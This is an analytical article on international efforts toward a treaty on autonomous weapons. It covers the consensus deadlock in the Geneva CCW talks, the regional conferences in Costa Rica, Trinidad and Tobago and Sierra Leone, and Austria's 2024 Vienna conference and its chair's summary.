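# The Vienna conference and the regional conferences on autonomous weapons

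## Why supporters of a treaty began meeting outside the Geneva talks

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. States have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of arms. Many of them want a new treaty on autonomous weapons, but by 2023 the talks had not come close to producing one. In 2023 and 2024, governments that favour a treaty held their own conferences in Costa Rica, Trinidad and Tobago, Sierra Leone and Austria, and included campaign groups and other non-governmental organisations.

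### The weapons and the rules that supporters want

Austria gave the definition above to the UN Secretary-General in 2024. It is close to the working definition of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). States have not agreed on a definition, as governments acknowledged in their replies for the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). Missile-defence batteries show why agreement is hard. Suppose a crew switches on a battery, its radar picks up an object, its software classes the object as an incoming missile, and the battery fires without anyone approving that shot. Under Austria's definition, the battery is an autonomous weapons system. Several states want to exclude such systems, pointing out that they are defensive, that their algorithms are deterministic (the same input always produces the same response), and that armed forces have used them for decades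 without legal controversy.

Treaty supporters accept that existing law applies to autonomous weapons, but they object that its general rules leave too much open. Austria considers existing law "fully applicable", including international humanitarian law, the body of law that governs conduct in war. The UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president write in *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General and the President* that, without a specific agreement, states can hold different views about how the general rules apply to these weapons.

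Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) makes the stronger claim that machines lack the judgment and compassion that compliance with the law requires, and that when one kills unlawfully, there may be nobody a court can hold responsible. Austria also expects police and others to use these weapons outside armed conflict, where human rights law matters more than the law of war. Rules on conduct in battle hardly address other dangers, such as an arms race or the spread of the weapons to armed groups.

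The argument about differing interpretations is probably the safest of these because, unlike the claim that machines cannot comply, it does not depend on predicting what machines will be able to do.

Most supporters favour a two-tier treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate all others. Austria would prohibit weapons whose effects people cannot adequately explain, predict or control, and weapons that select and engage people in ways that violate human dignity, the principles of humanity or the dictates of public conscience. All other autonomous weapons would remain legal, subject to rules that keep them under meaningful human control.

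Those who agree on this structure still disagree somewhat about which weapons to prohibit. Human Rights Watch wants to prohibit all autonomous weapons that target people, while Austria's wording leaves room to argue that some of them do not violate dignity. In July 2022, seven European states proposed a narrower prohibition that would cover only weapons that lack human control altogether.

Meaningful human control is the standard that people must understand, foresee and be able to limit what a weapon does when they use it. Under Austria's conditions for this, users need a functional understanding of the system and an adequate assessment of the context in which they will use it. They then use both to set limits on the duration of use, the geographical area, the number of engagements and the types of targets. The crew of the missile battery, for instance, would have to know what its software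 classifies as a missile, when it makes mistakes, and whether airliners cross the area. They might then restrict the battery to fast objects within a set zone, during the hours when they expect an attack.

An operator must also be able to judge the foreseeable effects on legal and moral grounds, so pressing a button is not enough. Austria wants users and developers to keep reviewing a system for changes in how it functions, including those caused by machine learning, because a weapon that keeps learning may come to behave differently from the one its operators trained on. Not everyone accepts the standard. The replies to the Secretary-General included the view that no single standard could suitably describe human control over all these weapons.

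### How one objection stops a proposal

The CCW's structure seems suited to such rules, but its parties have not adopted a new protocol since 2003, when they agreed one on unexploded and abandoned munitions. The CCW consists of a framework convention and separate protocols, each on a type of weapon, and any party may propose a new protocol at any time. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a guide by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, lists five protocols. Treaty supporters have in mind an early ban like the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, which the parties agreed before anyone had used such a weapon.

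The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) held informal meetings of experts on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that they set up a Group of Governmental Experts at their review conference in December 2016. The United States had thought a formal group premature, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring project, and Russia had urged caution because there was no standard definition. The group has met since 2017 and is open to all CCW parties. It adopted eleven nonbinding guiding principles in 2018 and 2019.

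The obstacle is the CCW's practice of deciding by consensus. A 2005 UN legal opinion, quoted by Human Rights Watch, defines consensus as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority". One party can therefore defeat a proposal by objecting, even if every other party agrees.

A single objection can block a proposal for a treaty at several stages. The Group of Governmental Experts must adopt an agenda before it can formally discuss anything. After the discussion, its members must agree on a report, and any recommendation to which one of them objects fails. The matter then goes to the annual meeting of the parties or, every fifth year, to a review conference. That meeting decides the group's mandate, which UNODA explains may be to negotiate a new protocol or only to study a problem. One objection at the meeting keeps negotiation out of the mandate. The group then returns to its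 discussions, and the process repeats the following year.

The group of experts could not agree on any recommendation to the review conference of December 2021. At the conference, many states called for a binding instrument, while Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed one. The parties settled on a mandate to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". In March 2022 Russia refused to adopt the agenda, saying that sanctions imposed after its invasion of Ukraine kept its representatives from travelling to Geneva. The group spent two of its five days on that dispute and the other three in informal closed sessions. In July most states backed a German proposal for 20 days of meetings in 2023, but Russia and a few others dissented, and the group left open whether it would meet for 20 days or 10.

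At the end of the 2021 conference, Switzerland and 15 other states protested that parties should not abuse the forum's "consensus practice". The forum decides by consensus as a matter of practice. The rule on decisions in the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) does not mention consensus and only refers back to Article 8 of the convention. Parties can still reach agreement this way, as they did when they banned blinding lasers, but only if the least willing party accepts it. On autonomous weapons, the least willing parties included states with a strong military interest in the technology.

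### Who could speak in Geneva, and who was absent

Observers are participants that are not parties to the CCW and have no part in its decisions. Under the 2006 draft rules, their rights depend on what kind of observer they are. States outside the convention may take part as observers. The ICRC and organisations with observer status at the UN, such as the European Union, may join the deliberations, including those of committees and working groups. Non-governmental organisations may attend public meetings, receive documents on request and submit papers on matters in which they have special competence. To speak in a plenary meeting, they need an invitation from the presiding officer and the approval of the meeting. Working groups normally meet in private, and the parties may close other meetings too, for example to negotiate a proposal.

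In practice the parties often allowed wider participation than this. The United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) lists seven non-governmental organisations and the ICRC among the speakers in the opening debate. UNODA describes the Group of Governmental Experts as open to civil society, academia and states outside the CCW.

A right to speak is weak when it depends on the approval of a body that works by consensus. In July 2022, Russia and India interrupted a non-governmental organisation that was commenting on the group's draft report, arguing that civil society could not comment on a text the parties were debating. Austria, Mexico, the United States and others defended the speaker, and the chair let the organisation continue. Russia tried again on the last day and failed. At the parties' annual meeting in November 2023, Russia objected to the participation of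 observers in general, including the ICRC and UN agencies. Varella and Acheson (2023) reported in *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes* that Russia wanted observers to speak only in informal mode.

Many governments did not take part in the Geneva talks. The CCW had 126 parties in July 2023, about two-thirds of the UN's membership. The non-parties in UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, a list from March 2025, include Indonesia, Malaysia, Kenya, Ghana, Ethiopia and most of the Pacific island states. Membership was especially low in the Caribbean. Michael Jones, who headed the security agency of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM), told a regional workshop in July 2023 that only four CARICOM states were parties, the Jamaica Observer (2023) reported. "Hence, our voices are not heard," Jones said.

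The official list confirms the count. Antigua and Barbuda, Grenada, Jamaica, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines were parties. The Bahamas, Barbados, Belize, Dominica, Guyana, Haiti, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia, Suriname, and Trinidad and Tobago were not. Trinidad and Tobago did not deposit its instrument with the United Nations until July 2024.

These states could have attended the CCW talks in Geneva as observers, as ten non-party states did at the 2016 conference that created the Group of Governmental Experts. But no CARICOM state, party or otherwise, appears in that conference's list of participants. Jones said that only one Caribbean party had attended a CCW meeting on autonomous weapons since the talks began, and one aim of the workshop was to persuade more states in the region to join the convention.

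### The positions in early 2023

In November 2022 Human Rights Watch counted more than 70 states in favour of a new treaty. The ICRC also wanted one, as did Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of non-governmental organisations that Human Rights Watch co-founded. Supporters often speak of a much larger majority, based on the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of 125 states according to Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*. Venezuela, speaking for the movement in December 2021, told the CCW parties of an "urgent need" to pursue a binding instrument. The size of the majority depends on whether a bloc's statement is taken as the view of each member. India, for example, belongs to the movement but resisted a treaty.

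Among the opponents of a treaty, Russia rejected any new rules, while the United States accepted guidance for states as long as it was voluntary. In March 2022 the United States led a group of six states that proposed "principles and best practices" to strengthen compliance with existing law. On 16 February 2023 it presented a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which was also not legally binding.

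Both governments and India argued in July 2022 that autonomous weapons can reduce civilian casualties and remain under human control. Russia added that a machine cannot "panic" as a soldier can. Cuba replied that the human tendency to panic might be a good thing. Human Rights Watch, which was campaigning for the treaty, reported these exchanges, and the opponents would no doubt have put their case more fully.

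The argument about casualties deserves a serious answer, because if a weapon did hit fewer civilians, banning it could lead to more deaths. The argument applies mainly to the proposed ban on weapons that target people. It is weaker against the rest of the two-tier approach, because a weapon that reliably spared civilians would presumably have predictable effects, and states could keep using it under regulation.

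Another reason for some governments to stay in the CCW was that all the major military powers could take part there. In response, Human Rights Watch cited the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, which states negotiated outside the CCW under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote. China, Russia and the United States have joined neither treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated the same way might therefore bind few of the states that build such weapons, though campaigners expect it to stigmatise them even among states that do not join.

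On 5 October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, sided with the treaty's supporters in a joint call for states to open negotiations on a legally binding instrument and conclude them by 2026. They wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict, giving weapons controlled by machine learning algorithms as an example. For all other autonomous weapons, they asked for limits on place, time, targets and the scale of force, and for people to be able to supervise the weapons and switch them off. The call did not bind any state or specify where the negotiations should take place.

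By then, Costa Rica had looked beyond Geneva. "We cannot wait any longer," its vice minister of multilateral affairs, Christian Guillermet-Fernández, told a meeting of campaigners there in February 2023, according to Human Rights Watch's *Digital Dehumanization Paves Way for Killer Robots*. Later that month the government convened the first of the regional conferences. In its comment *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* (2023), the campaign group Article 36 welcomed the conference for making political work outside the CCW normal and for bringing in Caribbean states that had no seat there.

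States that wanted a treaty met outside Geneva so that they could commit themselves to one without giving its opponents a veto. Meeting elsewhere also let the hosts choose whom to admit, so they could give a proper hearing to governments outside the CCW and to organisations that needed permission to speak in Geneva.

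## The regional conferences in Costa Rica, Trinidad and Tobago and Sierra Leone

Between February 2023 and April 2024, governments in Latin America, the Caribbean and West Africa issued three joint texts in favour of a treaty on autonomous weapons, each at a regional conference. Non-governmental organisations helped to organise the first two conferences and spoke at all three. The texts, whether called communiqués or declarations, are political statements that parliaments do not ratify and that have no legal force. A text can still embarrass a government that later ignores it, and diplomats can repeat its agreed wording elsewhere.

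### Costa Rica, 23–24 February 2023

Costa Rica's government hosted the first conference in Belén, near San José. Its partner was the Foundation for Peace and Democracy (FUNPADEM), a Costa Rican non-governmental organisation, according to *Regional Conference on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons*, a notice from the Canadian disarmament group Project Ploughshares.

Twenty-nine Latin American and Caribbean states took part, according to Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward*, a statement by campaigners in New Zealand. Just Security reported that another 13 countries attended as observers, including Austria, Germany, Japan, the Philippines, Russia and the United States. Russia and the United States had a veto in Geneva, but as observers they could not block the joint text that the region's governments agreed on.

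Izumi Nakamitsu, the head of the UN's disarmament office, and the ICRC's president both addressed the conference and asked for a treaty. Many campaigners attended, and some were on the programme. Docherty, speaking for Human Rights Watch on an expert panel, focused on weapons that target people and weapons that apply force without meaningful human control (*Expert Panel on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons*, 2023).

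In the Belén Communiqué, the governments pledged to "collaborate to promote the urgent negotiation of an international legally binding instrument", with both prohibitions and regulations. According to the Costa Rica News' *Costa Rica Agrees on the Need to Regulate Autonomous Weapons*, they also pledged to actively help develop common positions for the negotiations and to strengthen their cooperation with international organisations, civil society and academia, drawing on their experience and support. They would continue discussing the subject among themselves to develop recommendations for the CCW "and other multilateral forums".

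Those last few words allowed for a treaty negotiated elsewhere without committing anyone to it. Mexico and Trinidad and Tobago went further at the conference and welcomed the idea of action in forums such as the UN General Assembly or the Human Rights Council, Just Security reported. Article 36, which was enthusiastic about the communiqué, acknowledged that the governments had not set out a specific roadmap.

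The usual count of states supporting the communiqué is 33, every independent state in Latin America and the Caribbean. The campaigners' list of participants has only 29, omitting Dominica, Grenada, Nicaragua, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. It is unclear how those four came to support the communiqué. An article in Just Security refers more cautiously to "over 30" states. The number is best read as a regional position, not as proof that 33 delegations examined the wording.

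Even so, the text was much stronger than the closest comparable document, the "call to action" on the responsible military use of AI issued a week earlier at a conference in The Hague. The Netherlands and South Korea hosted that conference jointly. The call to action gained the support of 57 countries but contained no proposal for new law.

### Trinidad and Tobago, 5–6 September 2023

Campaign groups played a larger part in the conference in Port of Spain. CARICOM (2023) named its security agency, IMPACS, as the host, working with Trinidad and Tobago's attorney general's office, Stop Killer Robots and Soka Gakkai International (SGI), a Buddhist organisation in the Stop Killer Robots coalition. CARICOM governments sent officials and ambassadors. Observer countries, the ICRC, UN agencies, academics and regional bodies such as the Caribbean Court of Justice also took part. Much of the audience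 probably did not specialise in arms control, because CMC's *The Caribbean should ban lethal autonomous weapons*, a shortened version of one address, describes the listeners as law enforcement officers, lawyers and diplomats.

Both non-governmental organisers also spoke. Hayley Ramsay-Jones of SGI was one of the opening speakers, alongside Trinidad and Tobago's attorney general and its minister of national security. SGI (2023) reports that she also spoke in a session on "intersectional perspectives" and that a colleague read out a statement calling for treaty negotiations. Stop Killer Robots made a statement too.

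It is harder to establish who wrote the conference's declaration. Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference* (2023) says that states agreed on it after "a series of consultations" but does not name the drafters.

In the CARICOM Declaration on Autonomous Weapons Systems, the states committed to "collaborate on endeavours aimed at negotiating" a treaty. They wanted it to prohibit unpredictable or uncontrollable weapons that can use force without meaningful human control, prohibit weapons "designed or employed to apply force against persons", and regulate all others. Orr (2023) had asked for almost exactly the same two prohibitions in *Regulating autonomous weapons*, a speech to the conference on behalf of the ICRC.

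Other passages deal with the region's weak position in the Geneva talks. The states agreed to keep a unified stance in all relevant forums and to work with IMPACS to promote it. Richards (2023) reports in *Caribbean Moving Against "Killer Robots"* that they also asked development partners, companies and universities for money and technical help so that they could take a meaningful part in international discussions.

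#### Guns and gangs

Unlike most states in Geneva, the Caribbean governments came to the subject worried about gun crime, which is killing citizens in many of their countries. Few of them expect to fight an army with autonomous weapons. In SKNIS's *Declaration by Heads of Government War on Guns* (2023), published that April, CARICOM's leaders called the illegal export of guns from the United States a direct threat to their democracy. Wallace (2023), in *First Committee General Debate*, pointed out on CARICOM's behalf that its members neither make nor export conventional arms, yet have to divert money from development to deal with the illegal trade.

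Officials feared that autonomous weapons would follow the same route. The Jamaica Observer reported that Michael Jones of IMPACS had warned at the July 2023 workshop of their spread to gangs and terrorists, and had compared them with privately made firearms. Ronald Sanders, Antigua and Barbuda's ambassador to the United States, wrote of police forces "being overwhelmed by criminals armed with autonomous weapons". Delegates therefore asked for a treaty that takes account of diversion to armed groups and of the problems the weapons pose for policing and border security.

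A treaty might not help much with this, because gangs would not be parties to it and the gun trade that worries CARICOM is already illegal. A ban on weapons that target people could help indirectly, because smugglers could not get them from factories that did not make them. The manufacturing countries would have to join, however, and the United States, the source of the guns in the leaders' complaint, opposed a treaty. If Jones's comparison with privately made firearms holds, gangs might also assemble crude autonomous weapons from civilian drones and software, which an arms treaty would do little to prevent. Domestic law would then matter more. Trinidad and Tobago's attorney general, Reginald Armour, said he intended to recommend legislation to the cabinet.

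#### What standing the declaration has in CARICOM

There is no sign that CARICOM's highest body, the conference of heads of government, ever endorsed the declaration. Wallace, then Jamaica's ambassador to the UN, told the General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2023 that "States adopted" it in Port of Spain. In the same speech he credited the heads of government with a declaration on crime and violence, so the difference in wording was probably deliberate. CARICOM recalled the text in its 2025 statement to the committee, again without mentioning the heads.

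CARICOM does treat the declaration as its own position. Wallace was speaking for all 14 member states. The community also submitted the declaration to the UN Secretary-General in 2024, according to Automated Decision Research's *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024). Diplomats and security officials adopted the position and keep repeating it, but the region's leaders have not made a decision on it.

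### Sierra Leone, 17–18 April 2024

Luxembourg also held a conference on 25–26 April 2023, and the Philippines held one on 13–14 December, according to the online chronology *Key dates*. Neither seems to have produced a joint text. Human Rights Watch (2024) said only that "most" of the five regional meetings issued communiqués, and the West African governments that met next cited only the communiqués from Belén and Port of Spain.

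Sierra Leone hosted the next regional conference in Freetown for the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS). It was the first African conference on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *ECOWAS states adopt Freetown Communiqué*. Its official theme included "a path towards the negotiation of a legally binding instrument". President Julius Maada Bio opened the meeting by welcoming the growing demand for a treaty.

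Neither Stop Killer Robots nor Article 36 names any non-governmental co-organiser. Article 36's *Sierra Leone Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspect* lists government officials, heads of regional and multilateral institutions, civil society organisations and other experts among the attendees. Richard Moyes, Article 36's managing director, spoke on an expert panel about which weapons a treaty should prohibit and how it should regulate the rest.

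The Freetown Communiqué contains four commitments, set out in ECOWAS's *Communiqué of the Regional Conference* (2024):

- to support the urgent negotiation of a legally binding instrument, with specific prohibitions and regulations;
- to strengthen regional cooperation and advance common positions that contribute to the wider effort for a treaty;
- to promote dialogue and collaboration with international organisations, civil society, academia and "other stakeholders";
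- to endorse "the process of working towards the emergence of a common regional position", and to work together on implementing it.

The last of these is much more tentative than the first. Governments that endorse working towards the emergence of a position do not yet have one, at least on the details. In the preamble they thank industry for its contribution to the debate, but their commitment to dialogue does not name it. This omission may not mean much, since "other stakeholders" could cover companies.

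The West African governments were as worried about armed groups as the Caribbean governments were about gangs. The preamble links the region's experience of armed conflict and terrorism to "inadequate international regulation" of the arms trade. It warns that autonomous weapons may become easy to copy and trade, and so reach criminal networks, terrorists and other armed groups. The governments also feared an arms race and damage to their efforts to build peace through economic and political integration.

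That integration was under strain at the time. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, which were all fighting jihadist insurgencies, had announced in January 2024 that they were leaving ECOWAS. The communiqué is in the name of "representatives of ECOWAS Member States" and does not say which countries or how many, so it does not show that all 15 members at the time supported it. The three departing states, which perhaps had the most direct experience of the problem, may have been absent.

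### How the treaty wording differs

All three groups of states asked for a two-tier treaty, but none set a deadline. They promised only to promote or support negotiations, and a government can meet that commitment by making a speech.

The main difference is that the Caribbean states said which weapons they wanted to prohibit. The governments in Belén did not say. Those in Freetown promised "specific prohibitions" but did not name any. In their preamble, they noted but did not join the UN Secretary-General's call to ban weapons that function without human control and cannot comply with the law of war.

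Leaving the prohibitions open allows governments with different treaties in mind to support the same text. A year later, three of the Belén states all supported a treaty but differed widely on what it should contain, according to summaries by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring project of Stop Killer Robots. Cuba wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons and to regulate semi-autonomous ones, including drones. Chile wanted to ban systems that are unpredictable or whose decisions nobody can explain, and to avoid using autonomous weapons in cities. El Salvador wanted to ban systems whose main purpose is to identify human targets.

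The states differed over the forum too. Those that met in Belén mentioned the CCW and left room for alternatives. Argentina and Chile still considered the CCW the appropriate place in 2024. The Caribbean states, most of them outside the CCW, encouraged work in the UN General Assembly and "other inclusive multilateral forums". The states that met in Freetown did not mention a forum in their commitments.

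### Whether the texts show what governments think

An opponent of a treaty could object that these texts are better evidence of the campaign's views than of the governments'. Organisers can shape a programme and help choose the speakers, and a small foreign ministry without a specialist on autonomous weapons may accept the wording it is offered.

The Caribbean text lends this some support. It contains "digital dehumanisation", a favourite phrase of the campaign, and a call for an "intersectional approach" to discrimination, which was the subject of the session where Ramsay-Jones spoke. At least one government sounded less certain than the declaration. Barbados told the conference that autonomous weapons could bring significant military advantage as well as ethical problems, and that the issue was "complex and contentious". Richards reported this in an article for a joint media project with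 SGI, which had little reason to exaggerate a delegation's doubts.

Freetown is a useful comparison because governments there demanded a treaty even though no campaign group was among the named organisers. The comparison is imperfect, since campaigners still spoke there and "digital dehumanization" also appears in that preamble. The African Group had already asked for a treaty with prohibitions and regulations in a 2021 statement, which the communiqué recalls. Several Latin American states had likewise expressed support in Geneva before the Belén conference in Costa Rica.

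In March 2023 the Ibero-American countries issued a special communiqué, SEGIB's *Comunicado especial sobre el impacto social y humanitario de las armas autónomas*, which recalled the Belén text and repeated the demand for a treaty. Twenty-two states sent it to the UN Secretary-General as a joint reply in 2024. They included Spain and Portugal, as well as Nicaragua, which was not on the list of participants in Belén. Costa Rica, Sierra Leone, and Trinidad and Tobago all sponsored the draft resolution on autonomous weapons that the United Nations published in October 2024.

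Since the conference, CARICOM's diplomats have twice left out the ban on weapons that target people. When Wallace presented the declaration to the UN a month after its adoption, he mentioned only the prohibition of unpredictable or uncontrollable weapons. CARICOM's 2025 statement backed a treaty and meaningful human control, but it also omitted the ban on targeting people. These were short passages in speeches about every kind of weapon, and the full declaration did go to the Secretary-General. Still, the omitted ban was the more contested of the two prohibitions.

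The objection is therefore somewhat persuasive about the details of the Caribbean text, but not very persuasive about the demand for a treaty. Few Caribbean governments had taken part in the Geneva talks, so the conference probably helped create a position as well as record one. According to TTT's *Human Impacts Of Autonomous Weapons In The Region*, Jones had wanted the region to build a shared understanding of the weapons and speak with a united voice.

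## Austria's Vienna conference of April 2024

Eleven days after the Freetown conference ended, Austria opened a much larger one in Vienna. Its foreign ministry held the two-day meeting, called "Humanity at the Crossroads", in the Hofburg palace on 29 and 30 April 2024. Austria counted more than 1,000 participants, including delegates from 144 states and people from technology companies, universities and civil society. The CCW had 126 parties at the time, so at least 18 of those states were not parties to it.

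Austria's official aims were to raise awareness and to "build momentum" for international rules, according to Arms Control Today's *Diplomatic Debate Over Autonomous Weapons Heats Up*. Alexander Kmentt, who ran disarmament policy at the foreign ministry, particularly wanted to interest governments in the UN General Assembly's work on the subject. The Secretary-General was about to report to the Assembly on autonomous weapons, and Austria planned to send him the conference's results.

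### Which military powers took part

The United States, Russia and China all attended and made statements. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems* lists 56 state delegations that spoke in the sessions for statements. India and Israel are not among them, but they may still have attended, since most delegations did not speak.

Klare (2024) reported in *Strong Support at Conference for ‘Killer Robot’ Regulation* that the United States, Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan, Turkey and the United Kingdom indicated that the CCW remained the best forum for discussing regulation. Klare does not say what Russia or China told the conference. In a working paper that November, the Russian Federation (2024) called the CCW the "best suited forum" because it balances humanitarian concerns against national security through consensus.

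China's position is less clear. According to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #79 Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), Peixi Xu said in June 2025 that China would accept binding prohibitions if Britain, the United States and Russia agreed to total bans. That is a demanding condition, and Xu is a professor in Beijing, not a diplomat.

According to Klare, most participants seemed to favour abandoning the CCW and pursuing a treaty, preferably through the General Assembly, but this probably overstates the wish to leave. Chile, one of the states Klare cites as sharing this view, still considered the CCW the appropriate forum in 2024. A government can want a treaty without wanting to negotiate it outside the CCW, and the programme did not include a vote on whether to pursue a treaty or where to negotiate it.

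### How campaigners and experts took part

On 28 April, before the governments met, Stop Killer Robots, the Austrian Red Cross and the peace organisation PAX held a civil society forum called "Action at the Crossroads" in partnership with the Austrian government. Article 36's *Vienna Conference* describes a programme of panels, discussions and art. Stop Killer Robots' *Vienna conference affirms commitment to new international law* reports that some 60 of the coalition's campaigners came to the conference.

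Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype and of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, gave the keynote speech. He stressed the ethical problem of weapons that target people. Computer Weekly's *Global majority united on multilateral regulation of AI weapons* reported that he also called the CCW "completely paralysed" by its consensus rule. He then joined a panel with the ICRC's president and the foreign ministers of Austria, Bangladesh and Costa Rica.

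Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit organisation, sat on a second panel with the foreign ministers of Albania and Sierra Leone. He called the CCW process "a dead end" and wanted states to negotiate a treaty in the General Assembly. He also answered two common arguments for delay:

- The British government had said that defining autonomous weapons would be "a gift to our adversaries". Aguirre replied that other treaties, such as the one on biological weapons, do without precise definitions.
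- To the worry that a treaty would leave states exposed, he replied that they could still develop defences against autonomous weapons.

The second reply depends on what the treaty contains. Some of the best defences, such as missile-defence batteries, can be autonomous weapons under Austria's definition. A two-tier treaty could allow but regulate them, while a ban on every autonomous weapon would prohibit them.

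Four expert panels followed, on the future of conflict, human control, human dignity, and relations between people and technology. None of their 20 speakers was a diplomat, and roughly half were academics. Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, spoke on the first panel and Richard Moyes of Article 36 on the second. Moyes argued that military personnel must understand the system they operate and the setting in which they use it, and that states should prohibit any system that makes this impossible. Costa Rica, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, which had all hosted regional conferences, each provided a co-moderator.

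On the second afternoon, governments and non-governmental organisations made statements in the same sessions. Stop Killer Robots is third on the list of speakers, after the Philippines and Mexico. The other five organisations, including Amnesty International and Soka Gakkai, are listed after all the states. In its *Remarks to Vienna conference on autonomous weapons and the challenge of regulation*, Article 36 urged governments with general worries about ethics and bias to consider weapons that target people.

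As host, Austria set the programme in Vienna, so no state could veto a speaker. At CCW meetings in Geneva, a non-governmental organisation needs the meeting's approval to speak in a plenary, and Russia had objected to observers' participation there five months earlier. In Vienna, Russia shared the sessions for statements with six campaign groups.

Human Rights Watch's *Resounding Support for a ‘Killer Robots’ Treaty* (2024) records that nearly every speaker stressed the need for urgent action. This is weak evidence of what governments in general thought, because Austria picked the panels, and a host that wants a treaty can choose speakers who want one. The sessions for statements, where delegations spoke for themselves, are better evidence.

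### What the chair's summary contains

The conferences in Belén, Port of Spain and Freetown had produced joint texts. Austria instead planned from the start to issue a summary of the discussion in the chair's name, according to the conference's provisional programme, *Humanity at the Crossroads* (2024). The Austrian diplomat Andreas Bilgeri recalls in Ethik und Militär's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* that Kmentt read out the summary at the end.

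The chair wrote that human control "must prevail in the use of force" and that leaving machines to choose targets and decide over life and death would challenge "our global social contract and the UN Charter". The chair stated this as a principle and did not give a test of how much control is enough. Austria's own conditions for meaningful human control are much more specific.

The passage on targeting people is more contested, and the campaign groups quote it differently. Stop Killer Robots has "a most pressing ethical issue", while Article 36 has "the most pressing ethical issue". Only the second version ranks the problem above all others. Article 36 reports that the chair considered it one of several points of "central importance for future prohibitions and regulations". Either wording is much weaker than the CARICOM declaration's explicit ban on weapons that target people.

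The chair warned of two security risks: distance and dehumanisation could make leaders more willing to use force, and machines reacting to one another could escalate a conflict. Suppose two rival states deploy autonomous drones along a border. One side's drones treat a manoeuvre by the other's as an attack and fire, and the others fire back, perhaps before any commander has understood what happened. Keeping a person in charge of each system would help only if that person had time to intervene.

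The chair also found a "strong convergence" on the two-tier approach, under which states should explicitly prohibit autonomous weapons "that cannot be used in accordance with international law or that are ethically unacceptable" and appropriately regulate the rest. The first half of that prohibition would change little, since Austria (2025) itself told UN consultations the following year that any weapon incapable of complying with international law is already illegal. An explicit ban would make this clearer, but new restrictions would have to come mainly from the words "ethically unacceptable", and governments can agree on those words while disagreeing about which weapons they cover.

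Finally, the summary affirms "our strong commitment" to working urgently with all stakeholders toward a legal instrument on autonomous weapons. The sentence gives no deadline or forum, and it is unclear whom "our" refers to. AFP's *Vienna conference urges regulation of AI weapons* (2024) attributed the commitment to the whole group, although the text was Austria's and the United States and Russia were among those attending.

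### What weight the summary carries

Austria invited the states at the conference to associate themselves with the summary's "key points". Their responses would have shown who shared the commitment. However, Austria's submission to the Secretary-General gives the number of states that attended but not the number that accepted. Article 36, which reported the invitation, does not give that number either. Without it, the summary is evidence of little more than Austria's view of the discussion.

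The commitment reappeared in a pledge at the 34th International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent. Each state or national Red Cross or Red Crescent society that signed promised, in almost the same words as in Vienna, to work urgently for a legal instrument. The RCRC Conference's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the text of the pledge, adds that the instrument should prohibit systems that people cannot use lawfully and with meaningful human control. Governments that signed adopted the commitment as their own, which they had not done through the chair's summary. The commitment was still not demanding, because the only measure of progress was the meetings and initiatives that signatories organised, attended or supported.

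The most obvious weakness of the Vienna text is that a chair's summary binds nobody. However, the talks in Geneva were not producing much more at the time. After the Group of Governmental Experts met in August 2024, its chair, Robert in den Bosch, recorded the discussion in *Chair's summary* "under his sole authority". The Vienna text's lack of legal force was also deliberate. To negotiate a joint text with 144 states, Austria would have had to weaken the language for opponents of a treaty or leave them out.

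The widespread participation in the conference does not show a growing consensus that new binding rules are needed, although Stop Killer Robots wrote that it "clearly demonstrates the growing consensus" for them. Governments also attend conferences to defend their positions or to hear what others are planning. Klare reported that the organisers themselves acknowledged that the conference had reached no conclusion on how to regulate the weapons. Saferworld's *AI and autonomous weapons systems* found "radically divergent views" in Vienna on the form that regulation might take.

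Article 36 counted more than 110 states that had spoken in favour of a binding instrument. That count is a better measure of support than the attendance of 144 states in Vienna, because it is based on governments' stated positions.

### Why Austria wanted industry in the room

Austria argues for including non-governmental participants because diplomats and military experts know only part of the subject. Private companies do much of the design and development of autonomous weapons, and much of the technology also has civilian uses. Austria also expects police and armed groups to use the weapons, as well as armies. Bilgeri adds the political reason that campaigners mobilise states to take bolder positions.

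In its submission to the Secretary-General, Austria calls for the technology sector and industry to be "partners" in regulation, saying that they too want legal clarity. This is plausible because a company that spends years developing a weapon will want to know whether it can sell it. But clear rules can also be permissive, and a manufacturer may well prefer permissive rules.

The listed speakers in Vienna included Jaan Tallinn and a representative of the IEEE, an engineers' organisation that sets technical standards, but no arms manufacturer. Austria later held sessions at internet governance forums, where governments, companies, engineers and campaigners discuss the internet. These took place in Riyadh on 16 December 2024, Strasbourg on 12 May 2025 and Oslo on 26 June 2025. Benjamin Tallis of Helsing, a European arms manufacturer that makes military AI, spoke at the last two.

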